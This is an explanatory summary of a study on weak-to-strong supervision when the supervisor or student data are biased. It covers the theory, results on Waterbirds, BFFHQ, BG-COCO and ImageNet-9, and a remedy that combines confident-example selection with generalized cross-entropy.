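Liu, Dong and Lei studied weak supervisors that learn from biased data. They formed ten supervisor-student pairs from five pretrained vision models and trained only a classifier on top of each frozen model. They tested these pairs on four benchmarks, Waterbirds, BFFHQ, BG-COCO and ImageNet-9. The misleading clue is age in BFFHQ, where the task is to classify gender; an indoor or outdoor scene in BG-COCO, where the task is to tell cats from dogs; and the background in ImageNet-9, where the task is to classify nine kinds of object. Images that go against these patterns make up 0% to 5% of the original training sets, but the test sets are balanced.

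Two proportions govern the results: the share of exceptions in the supervisor's training data, $\eta_\ell$, and the share in the data that it labels for the student, $\eta_u$. Liu, Dong and Lei derive the effect for linear regression. If weak labels are plentiful and the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways, the errors on a balanced test are proportional to

$$\text{supervisor: } k + (0.5-\eta_\ell)^2 D, \qquad \text{student: } 1 + (\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2 D.$$

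Here $k$, which is at least 2, is larger when the supervisor represents the groups less efficiently, and $D$ measures how far apart the groups lie in its representation. With $k=2$, $D=20$ and $\eta_\ell=0.4$, the supervisor's error is 2.2. The student's error is 1.0 if its data have the same share of exceptions, but 2.8 if the share is only 0.1, and more weak labels do not remove this loss.

The experiments agreed with the theory in most cases. With a supervisor trained on balanced data, adding exceptions to the student's data increased the student's advantage over the supervisor in 36 of 40 combinations of pair and benchmark. With a supervisor trained on the original biased data, balancing the groups in the student's data reduced that advantage in 32 of 40. Balancing is a standard remedy for a known bias, but here it mostly gave the student more of the images that the supervisor was likely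 to mislabel.

The theory assumes that both models can represent the truth, so even a supervisor trained on biased data would make no errors if it had unlimited correct labels. The theory therefore doesn't cover a supervisor that lacks a concept and would remain wrong however much training data it had.

Liu, Dong and Lei also propose a remedy for mismatched proportions. After naive fine-tuning, they select the examples on which the student is most confident, then retrain it on those examples' weak labels using generalized cross-entropy. The method needs no group labels for training. The table shows the mean relative improvement over naive fine-tuning in per cent.

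| Benchmark | Balanced supervisor data, biased student data: average accuracy | Same: worst group | Biased supervisor data, balanced student data: average accuracy | Same: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 6.32 | 10.12 | 7.72 | 32.15 |
| BFFHQ | 5.52 | 4.06 | 3.12 | 3.57 |
| BG-COCO | 10.51 | 11.76 | 4.50 | 3.71 |
| ImageNet-9 | 12.23 | – | 11.23 | – |

Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 combinations of pair, benchmark and setting. These gains are relative, so a 7% improvement on an accuracy of 80% is 5.6 points, and they are not PGR values. Liu, Dong and Lei tried several values for the share of examples to keep and for the loss's exponent. When they needed a validation set, they took it from the balanced test data, which have true labels, so the gains may be overstated.

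Selection and the robust loss, generalized cross-entropy, both improved average accuracy. With a biased supervisor, selection added 2.7 to 5.1 points, while the loss added only 0.5 to 1.0. With a balanced supervisor and biased student data, the loss added 1.0 to 3.5 points. Burns and colleagues had found no benefit from this loss, but they did not combine it with selection.

When the supervisor was biased, the student's most confident examples were almost all images with a matching background, and nearly all of them had correct weak labels. The method therefore discards the exceptions, images whose background doesn't match, as noise handling does, yet accuracy on the worst group rose. The rise makes sense if the supervisor had mislabelled many of the exceptions and the student's pretrained features were good enough to classify them without those labels. A student that needed the exceptions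 to learn to tell bird from background would probably have done worse.

Liu, Dong and Lei also tested the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues on Waterbirds. With a biased supervisor, it improved average accuracy by about 1.8%, compared with 7.7% for Liu, Dong and Lei's own method. On the worst group, it improved accuracy by about 28.7%, close to their method's 32.2%. The confidence loss therefore provided much of the benefit for exceptions, even though it relies on the student's own predictions and has no specific mechanism for finding a bias.
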